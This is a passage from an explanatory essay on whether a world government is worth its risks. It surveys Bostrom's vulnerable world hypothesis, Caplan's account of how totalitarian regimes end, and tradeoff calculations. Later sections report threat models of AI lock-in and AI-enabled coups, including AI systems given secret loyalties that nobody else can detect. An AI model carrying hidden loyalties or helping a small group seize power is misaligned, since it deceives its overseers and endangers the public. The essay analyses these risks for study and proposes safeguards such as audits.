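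Rosenthal and Wong do think Europe's division mattered, but they regard it as harmful, with a lucky side effect. They argue that Europe was poor for most of its history because it was at war, while peace in China allowed large markets and low taxes. But war also drove European craftsmen behind city walls, where it made more sense to use machines.

Suppose a worker costs 10 a year in the countryside and 12 in a city, where food is more expensive. Each unit of capital costs 0.10 a year in the countryside and 0.08 in the city, where lenders can monitor borrowers more easily. A workshop with 70 units of capital per worker costs 17 per worker to run in the countryside and 17.6 in the city, so it stays in the countryside. If the risk of plunder adds 0.02 to the rural cost of each unit of capital, the rural total rises to 18.4 and the workshop moves to the city. Labour costs more there and capital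 costs less, so the owner has more reason to replace workers with machines. No ruler planned this, and the benefits took centuries to appear.

Competition did not reliably reward good government either. Rosenthal and Wong point out that the Netherlands in the seventeenth century and England in the eighteenth had more efficient economies than their rivals, but gained no territory in Europe. They gained colonies instead, and much of the harm fell on the people who already lived there.

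Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), relies much less on politics. By his account, which Rosenthal and Wong summarise, China and Europe had similar markets, consumption and life expectancy well into the eighteenth century. Europe then had two geographic advantages. England's coal lay close to cities that were running short of wood, and the Americas supplied land that Europe lacked. Scheidel replies that Europeans went overseas because their states were competing, and that a surviving Roman Empire would not have made the same effort. Competition between states may explain the colonies, but it cannot explain why England had coal near its cities.

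### An empire with neighbours

China and Europe also differed in their religions, writing systems and ways of choosing officials, and a comparison of two regions cannot separate the effects of these differences. Koyama, who has long argued that division was important, concedes that nobody yet knows "how much it mattered". He also notes that historians have studied India and the Middle East less closely on this question. The city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy offer some further support, because they were both divided and prosperous, but they were too small to hold off larger neighbours for ever.

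There is good evidence that division made ideas harder to suppress and kept one government's collapse from ruining a whole continent. The evidence that division made Europe rich is much weaker. Nor does the evidence show that a unified country must stagnate. China has grown extremely fast under a single government since about 1980.

It did so partly by adopting technology that other countries had developed. An empire that makes a mistake and falls behind can later copy what worked elsewhere, but a world government would have no other country to copy, and its critics could not publish their books abroad.

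A world government would also face no invaders, whereas steppe nomads had a part in China's deadliest wars before 1750. In Ko and colleagues' model, an empire without outside enemies spends nothing on its army, while rival states still arm against each other. But the model also implies that the ruler of such an empire has no reason to keep taxes low, because people revolt only when invaders harm them, so the ruler could keep all the savings from peace. Real people also rebel against rulers they hate, and rebels brought down several Chinese dynasties. A tyrannical world government could last indefinitely only if it found a way to prevent such rebellions.

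## World government as a remedy and as a danger

A world government could end an arms race by ordering every country to disarm, and end free riding on a climate treaty by taxing everyone's emissions. It could also become a tyranny, with no other country left to defeat it or take in its refugees. Whether the remedy is worth the danger depends on how likely disasters are without such a government and how long a tyranny would last.

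### A single agency at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The United Nations is not a singleton, because it can't make the United States or China obey it. Even a true world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth.

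The agency could be a state, but it could also be a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules, such as a ban on war, and otherwise goes unnoticed. It could even be a moral code. For example, a code might tell its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can recognise other followers, everyone else has a selfish reason to join, just as a trade penalty gives countries a reason to join a climate treaty.

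A singleton does not have to be a tyranny either. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and its citizens could disagree as much as those of any democracy do now. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races and Hanson's race to the stars.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. This trend is less clear in recent history, as the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193 since 1945, mostly because empires broke up.

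### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that people may need much stronger global government. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

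In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. Governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries. Eventually people would have blown up cities out of hatred or curiosity, or for ransom.

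The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

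He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
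| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

A race to build superintelligence could be of type 2a if the leading developer has to choose between launching an unsafe AI and letting a less careful rival go first.

Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Ending all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones would help, but it may only buy time. Reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction would help surprisingly little. Suppose 10,000 people would use a new weapon, and the number of users needed to devastate civilisation is unknown but lies between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing users to 5,000 then prevents disaster only if the number needed is between 5,000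 and 10,000, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent.

He thinks the two remaining remedies could work more generally. Preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every would-be attacker would deal with type 1, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate would deal with types 2a and 2b. Some dangers would need both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country with lax policing would endanger everyone, even if it was lax because its constitution protected privacy.

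Policing without global governance could make matters worse, because a state with more control over its own people may also be better at fighting wars. Neither remedy would do much about type 0, since even perfectly coordinated governments would go ahead with a technology they wrongly believed to be safe.

The argument is strongest if protection is much harder than destruction. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability disappears once people can afford a good defence. If cheap air filters and fast vaccines made an engineered virus no worse than flu, nobody would need to watch every amateur biologist.

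### A camera around every neck

To show what near-perfect policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyzes the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation, and monitors the officers too.

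He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost a little over $1 trillion a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He thinks the savings on ordinary crime could pay for it. The $140 is a price at which the scheme would be affordable, not an estimate of what the tags would cost now.

The harm from mistakes could be greater. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easy-to-make weapon of mass destruction, or at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the system identified all 8,000 but also wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000, it would accuse about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking people up even at that ratio.

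Bostrom argues that protection against black balls is a considerable reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. He explicitly does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. Readers have still taken the scheme for a proposal. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises "Bostrom's plan", and a commenter on the essay objected that Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of surveillance and global governance.

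He does take a position on timing, though. A dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build, so he considers building one in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler could switch it on, but argues that the risk might be worth accepting. Building the system carefully in calm times might also prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

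### How tyrannies have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan warns that uniting the world against global catastrophic risks could be worse than the risks. He asks why the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which tried to control almost every part of life, did not last longer.

Popular revolt had little to do with the end of totalitarian rule in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China. Hitler lost power because he attacked countries that could defeat him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and were secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Their successors made the changes. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards free markets. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union collapsed.

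Caplan thinks new leaders lost faith in their systems largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut its officials off from the outside world, as North Korea has tried to do. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its rivals can remove it at little risk.

Officials in a totalitarian world state would have no better country to compare it with, and the state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its subjects would also have nowhere else to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes this last point about any world government, good or bad.

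Caplan generalises from only three regimes, and North Korea doesn't fit his theory very well. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, even though neighbouring South Korea is much richer and freer. If a tyranny can last that long with rivals all around it, removing the rivals may add less to the danger than he thinks.

Foreign enemies can also help a tyrant. In George Orwell's *1984*, endless war between three totalitarian states keeps each of them stable. Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on an early extract from Caplan's chapter at Econlib (2005), argued that a world state would lack the external enemy that despots use as an excuse for extraordinary powers. This advantage is probably small, because a despot can blame rebels and traitors instead.

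Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He must therefore have thought the chance of all countries merging into one was at most about 20 per cent, since a higher chance would push the total above 5 per cent.

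He says the numbers are guesses, but they imply that political union would make lasting tyranny about 250 times as likely. He added at Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

He expects a world government, if one forms at all, to begin democratically. Countries might tire of negotiating environmental treaties one at a time, create a single agency for the whole environment, and put economic pressure on those that refused to join. An agency strong enough to do its job would control much of each country's economy, and might slowly turn into a government.

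Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that a democratic world government could still decay, and that nobody outside could then help. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, thinks people who study catastrophic risks have a libertarian bias, and reminds them that anarchy has risks too.

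### Officials who never die

If succession is the weak point of tyranny, technology might remove that weakness. Caplan mentions brain scans that reveal secret sceptics, and medicine that keeps a dictator alive. AI could remove it more directly, because AI officials would not age or retire. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. An institution could store its AI officials' goals in many places, compare the copies regularly and correct any that had changed.

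This could work so well because digital errors are easy to correct by majority vote. Suppose that each year, every copy of a law has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that the institution restores all copies to the majority version. Most copies would be wrong about once in 3,400 years if there were three copies, and about once in 2 billion years if there were eleven.

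A perfect copy of a law does not settle how to apply it to cases its drafters never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose preserving minds as well as texts, so that the institution can consult an AI, or even a simulated person, that understands what the founders wanted. This assumes that people can build AI that reliably shares their goals. If this works, the result is lock-in, since Riedel's definition, quoted in *What is lock-in?*, includes an AI singleton whose values don't change.

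Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists such institutions among several mechanisms fairly likely to arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today, though its author is not very confident that they will.

A world government could preserve its mistakes as faithfully as its good laws. Under Stalin, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko persuaded the Soviet government to suppress genetics. Biologists in other countries continued to study it, so Soviet scientists could learn from their work after Lysenko fell from favour in the 1960s. A world government that made a similar mistake would have no foreign research to learn from, and might never discover the error.

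Hanson raises a related worry in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Some kinds of systems innovate and grow while others decay and die, and he suggests that global governance could make the whole world more prone to decay. Decay might at least bring down a bad government, but the blog also argues that a world government could preserve itself more easily than other governments because it would face no outside threats, though it might promise more than it could deliver.

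The danger exists even if countries never agree to unite. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power. If a coup without AI needed the help of 1,000 soldiers and officials, each with a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody did would be about 1 in 23,000. If AI replaced all but ten of them, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

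Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Developers could build loyalties into AI systems that nobody else can detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. Their proposed remedies include rules against AI helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups.

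Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging AI teams to merge, but a single merged project would give its leaders the exclusive access that a coup requires. A coup inside a world government would also have no rival state to oppose it.

### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

If, without a world authority, there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe from which civilisation never recovers, civilisation would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 years and a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom *The Time of Perils* (2025) cites, puts the risk higher, at about one in six for this century, which is equivalent to about 0.18 per cent a year.

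Suppose that an authority would remove a catastrophic risk of 0.1 per cent a year, but has a 20 per cent chance of immediately becoming a permanent tyranny. If the tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe, the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent over any period. Without the authority, the chance falls to 80 per cent after ln(0.8)/ln(0.999) years, or about 223. People should therefore accept the authority only if they care mainly about the future beyond the next two centuries.

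In the last column of the table, the assumption is instead that the tyranny has a 1 per cent chance each year of giving way to a good authority, so it lasts 100 years on average.

| Years from now | No authority | Authority, tyranny permanent | Authority, tyranny can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 80% | 88% |
| 100 | 90% | 80% | 93% |
| 223 | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| 500 | 61% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 80% | almost 100% |

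If the tyranny can end, the authority breaks even after about 87 years instead of 223. That rises only to about 90 if the tyranny's fall also destroys the authority and brings back the old yearly risk. If the tyranny were permanent, the chance of it would have to fall from 20 per cent to about 8 for the authority to break even after 87 years. Making a tyranny reversible can therefore matter as much as making it less likely.

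The answer also depends on how bad the tyranny would be. If a permanent tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe, the authority breaks even after about 105 years. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and if it is twice as bad, the authority breaks even after about 510 years. The answer also depends on what people count. The table shows the chance that things are going well in a given year, but someone who wants as many good years as possible in total would prefer the authority only over a horizon of at least about 460 years, because the early years without it are mostly good.

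The most doubtful assumption is that the yearly risk never falls. Some philosophers think humanity is passing through a "time of perils" that will end once people have better technology or have spread to other planets. If the risk disappeared by itself after 100 years, the chance of survival would stay at 90 per cent, and an authority with a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would never be worthwhile.

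An authority could also turn bad later. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would only have replaced one risk with another of the same size. If each tyranny instead had a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, the world would spend about 9 per cent of its time under tyranny in the long run. That would be terrible, but less so than the permanent destruction of civilisation, which would also rule out the 91 per cent of the time spent free of tyranny.

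### Authorities with limits

Instead of creating a world government with power over everything, governments could reduce these risks by signing narrow treaties, each aimed at one danger. Suppose a set of such treaties removes a third of the yearly risk and adds only a 0.5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. The treaties would break even after about 15 years, and a world government wouldn't do better than them until about 330 years from now. Starting with treaties therefore makes sense for people who are unsure how long the danger will last.

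Narrow treaties fail when a danger appears that none of them covers. Countries then have to negotiate a new one, which can take decades, and Bostrom fears they may not have that long to deal with a new technology. Treaties can also grow, as the Montreal Protocol did when it expanded from a few chemicals to many. That expansion didn't threaten anyone's freedom, but Caplan's environmental agency would begin the same way.

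Another possibility is a strong authority over a single technology, as the Baruch Plan proposed for atomic energy. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. He also recommends background checks for staff at certain laboratories.

This kind of control depends on the dangerous work requiring rare equipment, so it fails once anyone can build the equipment at home. Confining it to AI is particularly hard because nearly every industry uses AI. An agency enforcing a permanent limit on computing power might eventually have to inspect ordinary offices and homes. The agency might also keep the most advanced AI for itself, which would make it an obvious target for a coup.

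Dividing an authority's powers would make it harder to capture. Suppose five independent bodies must all approve any use of emergency powers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control. The chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. But if each body also has a 10 per cent chance of blocking a needed action, the action goes ahead only 59 per cent of the time. The Security Council has this problem because any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

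If three votes out of five are enough, the tyrant's chance rises to about 0.9 per cent, and necessary actions go ahead 99 per cent of the time. Bostrom's "structured transparency" would apply a similar idea to surveillance by requiring several independent groups to permit the system to operate. These figures hold only if the bodies fail independently. If the same party controls all five, or if all five rely on AI from a company that has given it secret loyalties, five votes are no safer than one.

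Governments could also give an authority an expiry date, so that it would lose its powers after, say, 30 years unless its members voted to renew them. This would suit a time of perils, when people need protection for a century but not forever. An expiry date can come at a bad moment, as New START's did when no replacement was ready. A ruler can also ignore or evade it. The 1933 German law that let Hitler legislate without parliament was due to expire after four years, but by then parliament consisted of his supporters and renewed it.

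An expiry date works only if somebody outside the authority can enforce it. Member states could keep armies strong enough to remove an authority that refused to dissolve, but they could also use those armies against each other. An authority that disarmed them all would prevent war more reliably, but its members would have to trust it to give up power when its term ended.
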